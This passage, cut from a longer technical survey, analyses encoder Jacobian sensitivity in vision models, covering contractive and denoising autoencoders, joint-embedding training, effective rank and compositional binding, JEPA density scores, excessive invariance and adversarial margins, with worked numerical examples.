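Rifai and colleagues derive the same two extra terms in their technical report. The last term shrinks as the reconstruction error e shrinks, which leaves the Jacobian penalty. If the autoencoder has too few features to reconstruct its inputs well, e stays sizeable no matter how weak the noise is, so the last term remains.

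The target has to be the clean image. If it were the noisy copy, the target would also move by ε, and the penalty would become σ²‖J_r − I‖_F². Training would then push the autoencoder towards copying its input, including the noise.

Binary noise either changes pixel i by −xᵢ or leaves it unchanged, so a black pixel, whose value is zero, never changes. Training therefore does not push down the derivatives with respect to that pixel, but the Jacobian norm still includes them. Most pixels in a digit image are black, which may be why training with binary noise gave a norm nine times that from Gaussian noise on MNIST, while the two were almost equal on the photographs. It may also be why the model trained with binary noise is the one that does not follow the ordering.

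A low ‖J_r‖_F does not guarantee that the features change little with the input, because the decoder may be shrinking their changes. For example, a model with one input, one feature and untied weights can have the encoder f(x) = ax and the decoder g(h) = bh. Its denoising loss depends only on ab, so a = 10 and b = 0.09 give the same loss as a = 0.1 and b = 9, but the encoder's squared sensitivity is 100 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. Tied weights force a = b, so for the same ab the squared sensitivity is 0.9. The denoising models in the table all had tied weights, and without them their encoder norms would be much less informative.

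Rifai and colleagues also raise a practical objection to penalising J_r. The gradient of the reconstruction error reaches the encoder through the decoder's Jacobian, so if training lowers the penalty by shrinking that Jacobian, the reconstruction error may become harder to reduce.

Training a linear autoencoder with tied weights on noisy inputs gives sᵢ = vᵢ/(vᵢ + σ²). The expansion is exact here because the second derivatives of a linear map are zero.

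| Variance along the axis | Contractive penalty, λ = 0.2 | Gaussian noise, σ² = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.909 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.333 |

The two methods have nearly the same effect in directions where the data vary a lot. In directions where the data vary little, the contractive penalty reduces sᵢ to zero, but noise only makes it smaller. The noise penalty in this example is proportional to sᵢ², so shrinking sᵢ further lowers the penalty less and less as sᵢ approaches zero.

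### What the reconstruction reveals about the data

A denoising autoencoder sees a noisy input and has to guess the clean one. Under squared error, the best guess is the average of all clean inputs that could have produced it, weighted by how likely each of them is. Alain and Bengio proved that for small Gaussian noise this average is

r(x) = x + σ² ∇log p(x) + smaller terms

where p is the probability density of the data. The gradient of log p, called the score, points towards inputs that are more probable. Subtracting the input from the reconstruction and dividing by σ² therefore gives an estimate of the score, although training never uses p directly.

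Their second theorem covers an autoencoder that has no noise in its inputs and an explicit penalty σ²‖J_r‖_F² instead. The reconstruction has the same form, and its Jacobian is

J_r(x) = I + σ² ∇²log p(x) + smaller terms

with ∇² for the matrix of second derivatives. If the data lie close to a curved surface, log p falls off steeply as you leave it, so its second derivative across the surface is strongly negative and J_r contracts in that direction. Along the surface, log p changes slowly and J_r stays close to the identity.

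*Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models* (2013) presents this as the last step in work that began with a 2011 result by Vincent. According to *Representation Learning*, Vincent's result held for one form of autoencoder, and Alain and Bengio extended it to arbitrary encoders and decoders.

The theorems assume unlimited data, a network that can represent any function, and training that finds the exact minimum. The noise must also be small compared with the spread of the data. For Gaussian data with variance v along one axis, the score is −x/v, so the theorem predicts r(x) = (1 − σ²/v)x, while the exact answer is vx/(v + σ²). With σ² = 0.1 and v = 1, these are 0.9x and 0.909x, but with v = 0.05 they are −x and 0.333x. Real images probably vary very little in many directions, so noise that is faint to the eye may still be too strong for the formula to be accurate in those directions.

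Both results concern r and don't determine the encoder's sensitivity. If the decoder undoes an invertible change to the features, r and its link to the density stay the same, but the change can make ‖J‖_F arbitrarily large or small.

### Pulling two views together

Many newer encoders are trained without a decoder. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) describes the joint-embedding approach, in which the encoder receives several views of the same image, such as crops or blurred copies, and training makes the views' features agree or makes one view's features predictable from another's. This training is self-supervised, meaning that it needs no labels.

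Suppose the two views are x + δ₁ and x + δ₂, where δ₁ and δ₂ are independent and have the same mean and the same covariance matrix Σ. To first order the features differ by J(δ₁ − δ₂). The difference δ₁ − δ₂ has mean zero and covariance 2Σ, so

E‖f(x + δ₁) − f(x + δ₂)‖² ≈ 2 tr(JΣJᵀ)

With Σ = σ²I this is 2σ²‖J‖_F², twice the value for one noisy view and one clean one, because both views now move.

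The augmentations, the random changes that produce the views, determine Σ and therefore the input directions in which training lowers the encoder's sensitivity. At (1, 1), the toy encoder's Jacobian has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). If the augmentation raises or lowers both input components equally, with total variance s², the penalty is 90s². If it raises one component and lowers the other by the same amount, with the same total variance, the penalty is 10s². In the second case, training does not directly penalize the encoder's much stronger response to raising both components together.

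Real augmentations such as crops change an image far too much for a first-order formula to predict the value of the loss. The formula is still a guide to which input directions the encoder becomes less sensitive to near each image.

Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, argue that standard losses constrain the local input–output map only indirectly, through averages over perturbations. The formula for view agreement supports this. When Σ = σ²I, the loss depends on J only through ‖J‖_F², so it does not determine how the sensitivity is spread over directions.

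**Preventing collapse.** A constant encoder makes all views agree perfectly, and here there is no reconstruction error to rule it out. Balestriero and LeCun distinguish complete collapse, where all inputs get nearly the same features, from dimensional collapse, where the features occupy only a few of the available dimensions. Earlier methods prevented collapse by, for example, pushing the features of different images apart or removing correlations between features. Balestriero and LeCun replace these safeguards with a single term, SIGReg, which projects the features of many images onto random directions and pushes the distribution along each direction towards a Gaussian with variance 1.

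Fixing the variance also sets a lower bound on the sensitivity. Munn and colleagues assume a Poincaré inequality with constant c. Under this assumption, if each of the p features has variance 1, the average squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian is at least p/c, however strongly training pulls the views together.

An and colleagues removed SIGReg from one of their world models, in a task where an agent moves between two rooms. The typical distance between the encodings of different states fell from at least about 17 to 0.006, and the agent reached its goal in 33% of attempts instead of at least 96%. The collapsed model was still the steadiest of the four they compared by normalised displacement, and they could detect the failure only by separately checking whether states remained distinguishable.

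Even with SIGReg, training can still shrink features selectively to some extent. An image's feature vector can be written as a length ρ times a direction. If the directions of its views disagree by an amount D, the image adds about ρ²D to the loss. For example, if two images have disagreements of 0.1 and 0.4, and one vector has length 2 and the other length 1, together they add about 0.8 to the loss when the first image has the longer vector and 1.7 when the second does. Swapping the two lengths leaves their distribution unchanged, so a constraint on that distribution does not prevent the swap.

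*LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) reports this behavior in trained encoders. On a set of small photographs, images whose views disagreed more had shorter feature vectors. To explain why the features did not collapse, the paper proves that if their lengths follow the distribution expected for a Gaussian and their directions are uniform, every eigenvalue of their second-moment matrix lies within 2/√p of 1, however length and direction are related. With p = 400 features, that range is 0.9 to 1.1. Because feature length varies between images, a small ‖J(x)‖_F at one image may partly reflect a short feature vector. Computing the norm for features scaled to unit length is a useful check.

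Suppose the original photograph already contains camera noise n. The two views, x + n + δ₁ and x + n + δ₂, then share n, which cancels in their difference. The agreement loss therefore doesn't penalise the response to n unless the augmentations happen to perturb the image in similar directions. Encoding n can even help satisfy the term against collapse, since it makes different photographs easier to tell apart. *Breaking Noise Shortcuts in Self-Supervised Learning Via Noise-Aligned View Generation* (2026) makes the same point about views that come from one noisy image, and proposes augmentations that make the noise in the two views independent.

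*Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) shows that, for linear encoders, joint-embedding training recovers the solution for clean data only if the augmentations are sufficiently aligned with the irrelevant noise, even when the number of images grows without limit. A supervised model with enough examples does not need this alignment, because its training data includes many images with the same label but different noise.

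### Noise-augmented world models

An and colleagues trained their world models without a Jacobian penalty, adding only noise of varying strength to the training images. The squared Jacobian norm for the encoder and predictor together fell in all four control tasks. Shrinking features probably don't explain the drop, since the distances between different states stayed largely the same across noise levels.

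The effect on behaviour was large. The test measured how often a planner that used the model reached its goal when noise of standard deviation 0.08 was added to the images.

| Task | Success without noise in training | Success at the best training noise |
|---|---|---|
| Moving between two rooms | 68.8% | 97.1% |
| Pushing a block | 7.2% | 86.8% |
| Reaching with an arm | 18.2% | 83.3% |
| Moving a cube in 3D | 43.1% | 66.0% |

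Lower sensitivity explains only part of this improvement, because training with noise also helped the model in other ways. In the reaching task, it raised success on clean images from 59% to between 76% and 82%.

The tests also used blurred and shrunken images, which were not in the training data. On the reaching task, either change shifted the noise-trained model's predictions only about a fifth as far as the ordinary model's. On the cube task, the noise-trained model's predictions shifted 4% to 58% further than the ordinary model's in all six comparisons, and success hardly changed. This is expected from the formula with Σ. Independent pixel noise perturbs every direction a little, but blur and shrinking are large, structured changes, so a lower average sensitivity over all directions does not guarantee a smaller response to them.

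### When the target should move too

Janvier and Meunier connect training with noise to explicit penalties in their models of physical systems. Training a network F to give nearly the same output for x and x + ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise, penalises the length of Jε to first order, where J is the Jacobian of F at x. They equate the average length with ‖J‖_F, but only the average squared length equals ‖J‖_F², and the average length can be smaller than ‖J‖_F. If J has a single nonzero singular value, the average length is about 0.8 times the Frobenius norm.

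In one study, networks were trained on short simulations, with and without a penalty on ‖J‖_F² estimated from ten random probes, and tested on simulations five to eight times as long. The penalty helped on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard example of chaos, but did worst of the methods compared on a rotating rigid body. Its weight λ was tuned on short simulations, where an error that builds up slowly is hard to notice, so a better choice of λ might have helped more.

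Penalizing sensitivity may also cause errors when a network simulates a physical system. An encoder should often ignore small changes in its input, but a physical system responds to them, and the network has to reproduce that response. For example, suppose a system grows at the rate dx/dt = x, and we fit the rate ax with a penalty λa². If the training states have variance 1 and λ = 0.1, the fitted a is 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91 instead of 1. After 10 units of time, the simulated value is only about 40% of the true one.

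The remedy is to displace the input and the target together. Let F* be the true rate of change and J* its Jacobian. One existing method trains the network at points a short distance γ further along the direction of motion, with the true rate at those points as the target. To first order, Janvier and Meunier show, the error there is

F*(x) − F(x) + γ(J* − J)F*(x)

Driving the mismatch (J* − J)F*(x) to zero makes J match J* in the direction the system moves, and does not shrink J towards zero. Penalising this mismatch directly made long simulations more stable for both systems. A version that estimates the true acceleration from the observed path, without knowing F*, was the most accurate on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation.

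## Reading invariance from the Jacobian

An encoder is invariant to a change in the input if that change leaves its features the same. People usually want invariance to particular changes. For example, a postcode reader should return the same digit when the writing sits a pixel further left. The squared Frobenius norm adds up the responses to all input directions, so you can't tell from even a small total which changes leave the features the same.

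### Sensitivity in one direction

Let g(x, θ) be the image x after a transformation of size θ, such as a shift by θ pixels, with g(x, 0) = x. *Invariant backpropagation* (2015) defines the transformation's tangent vector, t, as the derivative of g with respect to θ at θ = 0. A small shift moves the image through the input space in the direction t. By the chain rule, the features change at the rate Jt, so ‖Jt‖² is the encoder's squared sensitivity to shifts.

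The shift direction t must be scaled to length 1 before the encoder's response to it can be compared with its response to other directions. The average of ‖Jv‖² over all unit directions v is ‖J‖_F²/d, where d is the input dimension. If an encoder of 784-pixel images has ‖J‖_F² = 784, this average is 1. If ‖Jt‖² = 0.04 for the scaled t, the encoder's squared response to shifts is 1/25 of the average.

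Suppose another encoder has a squared norm of 78.4. Its average response is only 0.1, but its response to shifts could be anything from 0 to 78.4. If that response is 2, a small shift moves its features about seven times as far as it moves those of the previous encoder, whose squared norm is ten times as large.

The singular values of J determine how unusual it is to fall 25 times below average. About 16% of random directions fall at least that far below if J has only one nonzero singular value, but practically none do if it has 25 equal nonzero ones. Random directions also look like pixel noise, while a shift changes whole edges at once. An encoder that responds weakly to all smooth changes could therefore seem invariant to shifts in particular.

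It is also useful to check how the encoder responds to a change that should matter. Liang and colleagues did this for encodings of brain artery trees, taking v as the direction in which a label, the person's sex, changes. They found that ‖Jv‖ correlated with performance on a later prediction task, so it could guide the choice of encoding.

The tangent vector describes only very small transformations. For a horizontal shift, it is the rate at which brightness changes from left to right across the image. *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (2021) advises against approximating shifts this way because brightness varies irregularly in real images. When a sine pattern shifts by one pixel, the error is about 10% of the distance between the original and shifted images if the pattern repeats every 32 pixels, and 81% if it repeats every 4. For such fine detail, it's better to encode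 the shifted image and measure how far the features have moved.

### Tangent propagation

Simard, Victorri and colleagues (1991), in *Tangent Prop*, turned this directional sensitivity into a training method. They knew in advance that a character recogniser should give the same output after small translations, rotations and changes of scale. Their scheme teaches a network the derivative of its outputs with respect to distortions that the designer chooses. For invariance, *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) explains, this derivative should be zero, so training penalises any other value. In the notation of *Semi-supervised Learning with GANs* (2017), the penalty is

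Σ_x Σ_t ‖J(x)t‖²

where the inner sum runs over the chosen tangent vectors at x, and J is the Jacobian of the class scores. Each term needs one Jacobian–vector product.

If the inner sum ran over d perpendicular unit vectors, it would equal ‖J‖_F², so the contractive penalty is tangent propagation applied to every direction. With 784 pixels and four tangent vectors (two shifts, a rotation and a change of scale), tangent propagation leaves at least 780 perpendicular directions unpenalized. Training with small random shifts as augmentations has the same effect as tangent propagation to first order, because the covariance of these shifts is a multiple of ttᵀ.

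According to *Invariant backpropagation*, the method takes a lot of computation, and the designer may have to write code for each transformation. *Semi-supervised Learning with GANs* avoids the hand-written transformations by training a generator, a network that produces images from a short list of numbers. The tangent vectors are then the main directions in which the image changes as those numbers vary. This can capture variations that nobody thought to list, such as the thickness of a pen stroke. But some of these directions may lead from one class to another, and invariance to those would be harmful.

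### Singular-value spectra

If you have no particular transformation in mind, you can look at all the singular values of J. Rifai and colleagues averaged them over a validation set of grey-scale photographs. Of the models they compared, the contractive autoencoder had the fewest large singular values and the steepest spectrum, followed by the denoising autoencoder.

They inferred that the photographs lie near a low-dimensional surface in the input space, and that the number of large singular values of the Jacobian should indicate the surface's dimension. The contractive penalty reduces the encoder's sensitivity to its input, but the reconstruction error limits this reduction in the directions in which the data vary. On this interpretation, the directions with large singular values run along the surface.

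The linear encoder from the previous section provides a test. Its squared singular value along an axis with variance vᵢ is 1 − λ/(2vᵢ), or zero if that is negative. For variances of 10, 1 and 0.05, the number of nonzero singular values depends on the penalty's weight:

| λ | Squared singular values | Apparent dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.998, 0.975, 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 0.99, 0.9, 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.85, 0, 0 | 1 |

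The data fill all three dimensions in every row. The spectrum shows in how many directions the data vary enough for the encoder to stay sensitive despite the penalty. This number equals the dimension of a surface only if the variances along the surface are much larger than those across it.

Saturation can also produce a steep spectrum. On the photographs, 86% of the contractive model's 1000 features were saturated, so only about 144 could respond strongly to any one image. Unless the saturated features had very large weights, the Jacobian could have at most about 144 large singular values, whatever the shape of the data. A better test would use synthetic images with a known number of degrees of freedom, but Rifai and colleagues report the spectrum only for the photographs.

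The inference also depends on the reconstruction error. An encoder that learns to give the same features for shifted copies of an image should have small singular values along shifts, even though shifts are among the most common variations in photographs. If that encoder had only a few large singular values, this would be evidence of what it has learned to discard.

### Contraction curves

The spectrum describes only the immediate neighbourhood of an image. To measure contraction further away, Rifai and colleagues chose random points on a sphere of radius r around each validation image. They divided the distance between each point's features and the image's features by r, then averaged the ratios. Plotting this average against r gives a contraction curve.

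For most of the models, the ratio fell steadily with distance. For the contractive autoencoder, it rose to a peak at roughly the largest distance between two training images and then fell.

A single sigmoid feature can produce both shapes. Take the feature s(10x + b), where s is the logistic sigmoid, and average the ratio over a step to the left and a step to the right from x = 0:

| Distance | Saturated start (b = −5) | Unsaturated start (b = 0) |
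|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.07 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The saturated feature is flat near the starting point and steep a short distance away. Far away, both versions have reached their limits, so moving further increases the input distance but not the feature distance.

Doubling every feature's value doubles the whole curve, so we can infer little from its height. But uniformly shrinking the features can't produce a rising curve, which is why Rifai and colleagues plotted it. When they stacked two contractive layers, the curve became flatter at short and medium distances, and its peak moved further out. They took this as evidence that deeper features are invariant over larger changes in the input.

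This conclusion holds for random directions. A random point as far away as another training image is still the original image covered in noise, so the curve doesn't show how the features change between one real image and another.

### Effective rank and compositional binding

Chung and Kim used the shape of the spectrum to predict compositional binding, the ability to keep track of combinations such as which object is in which position. Some encoders register that an image contains a circle and a square but not which one is on the left.

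In the test, the encoder gets a query image with two coloured shapes side by side and four candidates. The correct candidate has the same shapes in the same places but in entirely different colours. Two of the wrong ones swap the shapes, and the third shows one shape twice. The encoder's answer is the candidate whose feature vector makes the smallest angle with the query's. The test had 500 trials, and guessing would be right 25% of the time.

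Chung and Kim compared the accuracy of 26 pretrained vision encoders with the Jacobian effective rank,

(Σσᵢ)² / Σσᵢ²

averaged over 100 natural images. The denominator is the squared Frobenius norm if the sums include every singular value. For the toy encoder at (1, 1), the effective rank is 80/50 = 1.6.

Multiplying J by any nonzero number changes the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the effective rank does not measure the size of the response. The earlier encoder with a hundred singular values of 1 has an effective rank of 100. Shrinking them all to 0.1 lowers the squared Frobenius norm from 100 to 1 but leaves the effective rank unchanged.

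In practice, Chung and Kim estimated only 32 singular values per image, from 32 random directions. The sum in the denominator is therefore only part of the squared norm, and the result can't exceed 32. Encoders with 100 and 500 equal singular values would both score 32.

Effective rank had a correlation of 0.69 with binding accuracy, but statistics of how the feature vectors are spread over a data set had almost none. The correlation was 0.10 for one that applies a similar formula to the eigenvalues of the features' covariance matrix, and 0.11 for another that measures how much of the variance lies outside the main direction.

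| Encoder | Training task | Effective rank | Binding accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins (ResNet-50) | make views agree, decorrelate features | 28.8 | 44.6% |
| VICReg (ResNet-50) | make views agree, decorrelate features | 28.8 | 43.6% |
| SwAV (ResNet-50) | put views in the same cluster | 29.9 | 34.0% |
| DINOv2 (ViT-B/14) | match a teacher network's output | 24.2 | 30.2% |
| MoCo v3 (ViT-B/16) | tell an image's views from other images | 16.3 | 22.4% |
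| MAE (ViT-B/16) | reconstruct hidden patches | 27.9 | 18.2% |
| ConvNeXt (Large) | predict labels | 14.1 | 16.0% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | match images with captions | 20.8 | 13.8% |
| EVA-CLIP (ViT-L/14) | match images with captions | 18.1 | 9.0% |

The correlation depends heavily on three encoders. Barlow Twins, VICReg and SwAV have the highest effective ranks and accuracies, and are the only ResNet-50 networks in the comparison. Without them, the correlation falls to 0.46. Controlling for the number of parameters lowers it to 0.54.

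Only 5 of the 26 encoders scored above chance (25%). Many of the others scored too far below 25% for chance to explain, so they must have systematically picked a wrong candidate. An encoder that rejects the repeated shape and picks at random among the other three candidates would score 33%. Only Barlow Twins and VICReg clearly beat that, so the correlation mostly compares encoders that fail the test in different ways.

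To check whether architecture alone explains the differences, Chung and Kim measured the same 26 networks with random weights, using images of pure noise. Their effective ranks averaged 30.9 and did not correlate significantly with binding (−0.16). Training lowered the effective rank of every network, by 12.5 on average. But the untrained ResNet-50s scored 31.9 and most of the untrained transformers scored above 31, so close to the maximum of 32 that the measurement could hardly have shown a difference between architectures. More probes would make this control much more informative.

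The choice of images also affects how closely effective rank tracks accuracy. The trained encoders' rankings by effective rank and by accuracy have a correlation of 0.60 when the Jacobians come from natural images, and 0.38 when they come from noise.

### The SugarCrepe test

Chung and Kim also tested 13 versions of CLIP on SugarCrepe, a set of 7511 trials with natural images. The model has to choose between a correct caption and one with a small error, such as two swapped objects. The versions differ in size and training data but share a training objective, which is one of the main differences between the 26 encoders.

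The correlation with effective rank was again 0.69. With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.90. Accuracy at recognising ordinary photographs predicted the SugarCrepe scores almost as well, with a correlation of 0.67. When Chung and Kim controlled for that accuracy and for architecture, the correlation with effective rank was 0.70. The correlation with recognition accuracy, controlling for effective rank and architecture, was 0.34 and no longer significant.

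I think this is better evidence than the test with coloured shapes, because architecture and training objective can't explain it. It still covers only one family of models, and nobody changed the effective rank of a model to see whether its performance changed. Chung and Kim also don't report how well the Frobenius norm itself predicts either result.

### Which directions each objective leaves free

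Chung and Kim explain the differences by the training objectives. By the chain rule, the gradient of a loss with respect to the input is the gradient with respect to the features times J. To first order, they argue, the loss constrains J only along feature directions in which that gradient can point:

- For a classifier, these are the directions that separate the classes.
- For CLIP, they lie in the space that the caption vectors span.
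- For DINO and DINOv2, they lie in the space of the prototypes to which the network compares its features.
- For MAE, they are the directions that affect the decoder's reconstruction, and rescaling the features can be undone by the decoder.

This account doesn't explain why training lowers the effective rank. Random networks start with nearly equal estimated singular values, and training could leave these values unchanged in directions the loss doesn't constrain. Something else, such as weight decay, would have to shrink them.

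For Barlow Twins and VICReg, Chung and Kim claim that the loss acts on J directly. Barlow Twins computes the average product of the features of two views and pushes the entries for different features towards zero. They approximate this matrix by JΣJᵀ, where Σ is the covariance of the augmentations. But the two views have independent augmentations δ₁ and δ₂ with mean zero, so

E[(f + Jδ₁)(f + Jδ₂)ᵀ] = ffᵀ + J E[δ₁δ₂ᵀ] Jᵀ = ffᵀ

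Averaging over images removes the Jacobian and leaves the covariance of the features across the data set, the kind of global statistic that predicted binding poorly. VICReg computes the covariance within one set of views, where JΣJᵀ appears only as a term added to the covariance across images. If augmentations account for 1% of the features' variance, the loss mostly constrains the other 99%.

SwAV is another problem for the account because it has the highest effective rank of all 26 encoders, even though it doesn't decorrelate its features. The shared ResNet-50 architecture could explain this, and the random-weight control can't rule it out.

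The effective rank, measured at each layer, stays high throughout Barlow Twins and until the final projection layer in MAE. In CLIP and DINOv2 it drops sharply between blocks 5 and 8. In DINOv2 it falls as low as 4 and then partly recovers. Effective rank can recover because later layers can amplify directions that have become weak, whereas the ordinary rank of a product of Jacobians cannot recover as layers are added.

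### Log singular values as a measure of density

Another measure adds up the logarithms of the singular values. Suppose an encoder with one input and one feature has to spread its feature evenly between 0 and 1. Where the data are twice as dense, it has to stretch the input twice as much, so its slope at x equals the density of the data at x. For an invertible encoder with any number of components,

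log p(x) = log q(f(x)) + Σ log σᵢ

where p is the density of the inputs and q the density of the features.

Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Embeddings*, apply this idea to joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). They argue that the anti-collapse term also makes the encoder estimate the density of its training data. Their JEPA score is the sum of the log singular values of the Jacobian, and a high score should mean that similar images are common in the training data.

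The score leaves out log q, which varies relatively little for Gaussian features with many components because nearly all feature vectors have about the same length. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) tested a related case with Glow, an invertible network that gives both the Jacobian term and log q exactly. Among CIFAR-10 photographs, the Jacobian term had a rank correlation of 0.9975 with the full log density, compared with 0.588 for log q.

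The formula can fail when an encoder has fewer features than pixels, because such an encoder isn't invertible. Suppose an input has two independent components, x₁ is Gaussian with variance 1, and the augmentations change only x₂. The encoder f(x) = x₁ satisfies both parts of the training objective perfectly, since the views agree and the feature is Gaussian. Its Jacobian's only singular value is 1, so the score is zero at every input, however rare the value of x₂. The score therefore doesn't measure rarity in directions to which the encoder is invariant.

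The score also gives more weight to small singular values, and the Frobenius norm to large ones. Singular values of 10 and 0.1 give a squared norm of 100.01, and singular values of 1 and 1 give 2, but the score is zero in both cases. *LeCellModel* (Karin, Bakulin and Yosef, 2026) replaces singular values below 10⁻⁷ with 10⁻⁷ to keep the logarithm finite. One singular value falling from 1 to this limit lowers the score by 16.1, about as much as halving 23 others.

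Karin and colleagues apply the score to gene activity in single cells. Their data violate several assumptions of the theory, so they treat the score as relative and compare only cells of the same type. Differences in the score between types mostly reflect how many cells of each type the data set contains.

In *Beyond Generative Priors*, Park and Um (2026) use the score to steer an image generator towards rare images. They first ranked CIFAR-10 photographs by their DINOv2 scores. Of the 25 with the lowest scores, 15 were birds and 6 were aeroplanes, including many ostriches and stealth aircraft. This fits the idea that low scores mark unusual subjects, but the evidence is weak because the sample is small and there was no independent measure of rarity.

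Computing every singular value at each step of image generation would take too long, so Park and Um use about 10. Their error bound, which contains the squared Frobenius norm of the part of J they leave out, limits only how far the full score can exceed the estimate. The full score can be far below the estimate if the omitted singular values are close to zero.

### The average sensitivity matrix

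The JEPA score and the effective rank discard the directions that go with the singular values. Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, keep them to measure how different two images look to people. They use a small version of DINOv2, which divides an image into patches and describes each by a token of 384 numbers. Their J contains the derivatives of the network's final output with respect to one patch's token after the first of 12 blocks, so its columns stand for token components instead of pixels. They then compute the average

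M = E[JᵀJ]

over patches and images. The trace of M is the average squared Frobenius norm of J, and its eigenvectors show which changes to a token affect the output most. The 64 leading eigenvectors, out of 384, account for 76.5% of the trace.

To compare two images, the method takes the difference between their tokens at each patch and keeps only the components along these 64 directions. It adds a smaller term for the angle between the final outputs. Fitting M took 35 seconds on 100 unlabelled images and used random probes like those for the Frobenius norm.

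For example, two damaged versions of one test photograph had almost equal pixel errors, but people rated the one with colour noise 4.47 and the one with heavy JPEG compression 1.66, where higher is better. The 64 directions contained 6.4% of the squared token change for the noise and 14.3% for the compression, giving distances of 0.129 and 0.516.

Saini and colleagues also replaced the 64 directions with other choices and averaged the rank correlation with human ratings over four databases:

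| Directions | Correlation |
|---|---|
| All 384 | 0.772 |
| 64 random directions | 0.772 |
| 64 directions with the most variance | 0.851 |
| 64 leading eigenvectors of M | 0.905 |

The full method, which also blurs colour slightly and includes the output term, scored 0.926, the highest in a comparison that included 16 distances and a faster variant of the method. It did worse on PIPAL, a set of restored and generated images, scoring 0.624 against 0.759 for DreamSim, which learns from human judgements. Saini and colleagues also used human ratings to choose among 245 configurations of their method.

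Weighting the 64 directions by their eigenvalues worked less well than weighting them equally (0.897 against 0.916). The encoder's sensitivity was useful for choosing the directions, but its exact size in each direction predicted poorly what people notice.

Each patch has 588 pixel values and contributes only 64 numbers to the main term. To first order, changes along at least 89% of pixel directions therefore leave that term unchanged. This invariance is useful if people can't see those changes either, but the construction doesn't guarantee that.

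### When features ignore too much

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, study changes to an image that alter what it shows but not the network's output. These are the opposite of the better-known adversarial perturbations, which alter the output but not what people see.

In one experiment, a network learned to classify points in 100 dimensions as lying on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 10. The network was invertible, so its 100 outputs determined the input exactly. Two outputs served as class scores, the other 98 went unused, and the classifier reached 100% accuracy.

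They then combined the class scores of one point with the other 98 outputs of a second point and ran the network backwards. This produced an input with exactly the first point's class scores. In the plane through such an input and a data point, they could move from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's decision. A second classifier, trained on the 98 unused outputs, did not fail in this plane, so the missing information was still in the network.

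Perfect accuracy and this failure can occur together. Suppose the feature is the sum of the squares of the first 60 coordinates, and the classifier chooses the outer sphere if the sum exceeds 6. For random points, the sum is about 0.6 on the inner sphere and about 60 on the outer one, so errors practically never happen. But enlarging the other 40 coordinates can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one while the feature stays at 0.6.

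The Jacobian norm does not reveal the failure. At a typical inner point the squared norm is 2.4, so the average over directions is 0.024. The response to moving straight outwards is 1.44, which is 60 times the average, so the feature would appear to work even in a directional test along the most natural change of class. The failure appears only along the 40 coordinates that the feature leaves out.

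Jacobsen and colleagues found the same failure with photographs. Their invertible ImageNet classifier had an error rate of 29.5%, similar to that of a standard ResNet-18. By swapping the unused outputs, they made images that looked like different subjects but had identical scores for all 1000 classes. An attack on an ordinary ResNet-152 produced images with nearly identical scores.

Any network that reduces a photograph to 1000 scores must have many directions of zero response. These directions are harmful when moving the image along them changes its correct label. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this problem to the cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all of it. They propose training a second classifier to predict the label from the unused outputs, while training the network to make this impossible. Under certain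 assumptions about how the data change, they prove that the class scores then retain all the information about the label.

Lowering an encoder's sensitivity can make excessive invariance worse. Images of a 4 and a 9 may differ by one short stroke. If the images are 3 apart and the encoder's local Lipschitz constant is 0.1, their features can be at most 0.3 apart, even if the classifier needs features to be 1 apart to distinguish the digits reliably. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) examines this conflict.

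## Sensitivity and adversarial vulnerability

An adversarial perturbation does harm when it changes the predicted class. A large change in the features may not be enough, because the classifier head may be insensitive to the direction of that change, or the features may start far from the decision boundary.

### The distance to a wrong decision

Suppose a linear head gives class i the score wᵢ·f(x) + bᵢ and picks the class with the highest score. If it picks i, its margin over another class j is

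m = (wᵢ − wⱼ)·f(x) + bᵢ − bⱼ

To first order, a perturbation δ changes the margin by (wᵢ − wⱼ)ᵀJδ. Write g for (wᵢ − wⱼ)ᵀJ, the gradient of the margin with respect to the input. Of all perturbations of length r, the one that points directly against g lowers the margin most, by r‖g‖. The margin reaches zero when r‖g‖ = m, so the distance to the border between the two classes is approximately

m / ‖(wᵢ − wⱼ)ᵀJ‖

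The nearest border is with the class j that has the smallest ratio, which is not necessarily the class with the second-highest score.

The toy classifier from the discussion of scale chooses class A if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.5. At the input (1, 1), the margin is 0.5 and the weight difference is (1, 1), so g = (7, 5), with length 8.60. The formula therefore estimates the distance to the decision boundary as 0.5/8.60 ≈ 0.058. Moving the input along −(7, 5) changes the decision after a distance of 0.067, because the features become less steep as both input components fall.

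A guarantee requires a Lipschitz constant instead of J. Let L be the encoder's local Lipschitz constant on a ball of radius R around x. A perturbation of length r inside the ball moves the features by at most Lr, and the margin therefore falls by at most ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖Lr. Class j can't overtake class i within the radius

min(R, m / (‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖L))

For the toy encoder and R = 0.05, L is about 8.72, which guarantees a radius of 0.041. This radius is smaller than the first-order estimate because L is the slope at the steepest point in the ball and because the bound assumes that the features move straight towards the border.

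The guaranteed radius also can't exceed R, the radius of the ball on which the bound on L holds. Certified bounds such as those of Xu and Sivaranjani can be much lower on a smaller ball, but shrinking the ball also reduces R. Suppose that the bound on L is 80 within radius 1/2 and 20 within radius 1/256, and that the weight difference has length 1. For a margin of 10, the larger ball guarantees a radius of 10/80 = 0.125. The smaller ball guarantees only 1/256, or about 0.004, because the bound of 20 doesn't apply any further out.

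### When the norm falls and the risk does not

The distance depends on the ratio of the margin to the gradient, so a smaller Jacobian doesn't help if the margin shrinks in proportion. Here are four encoders with the same head:

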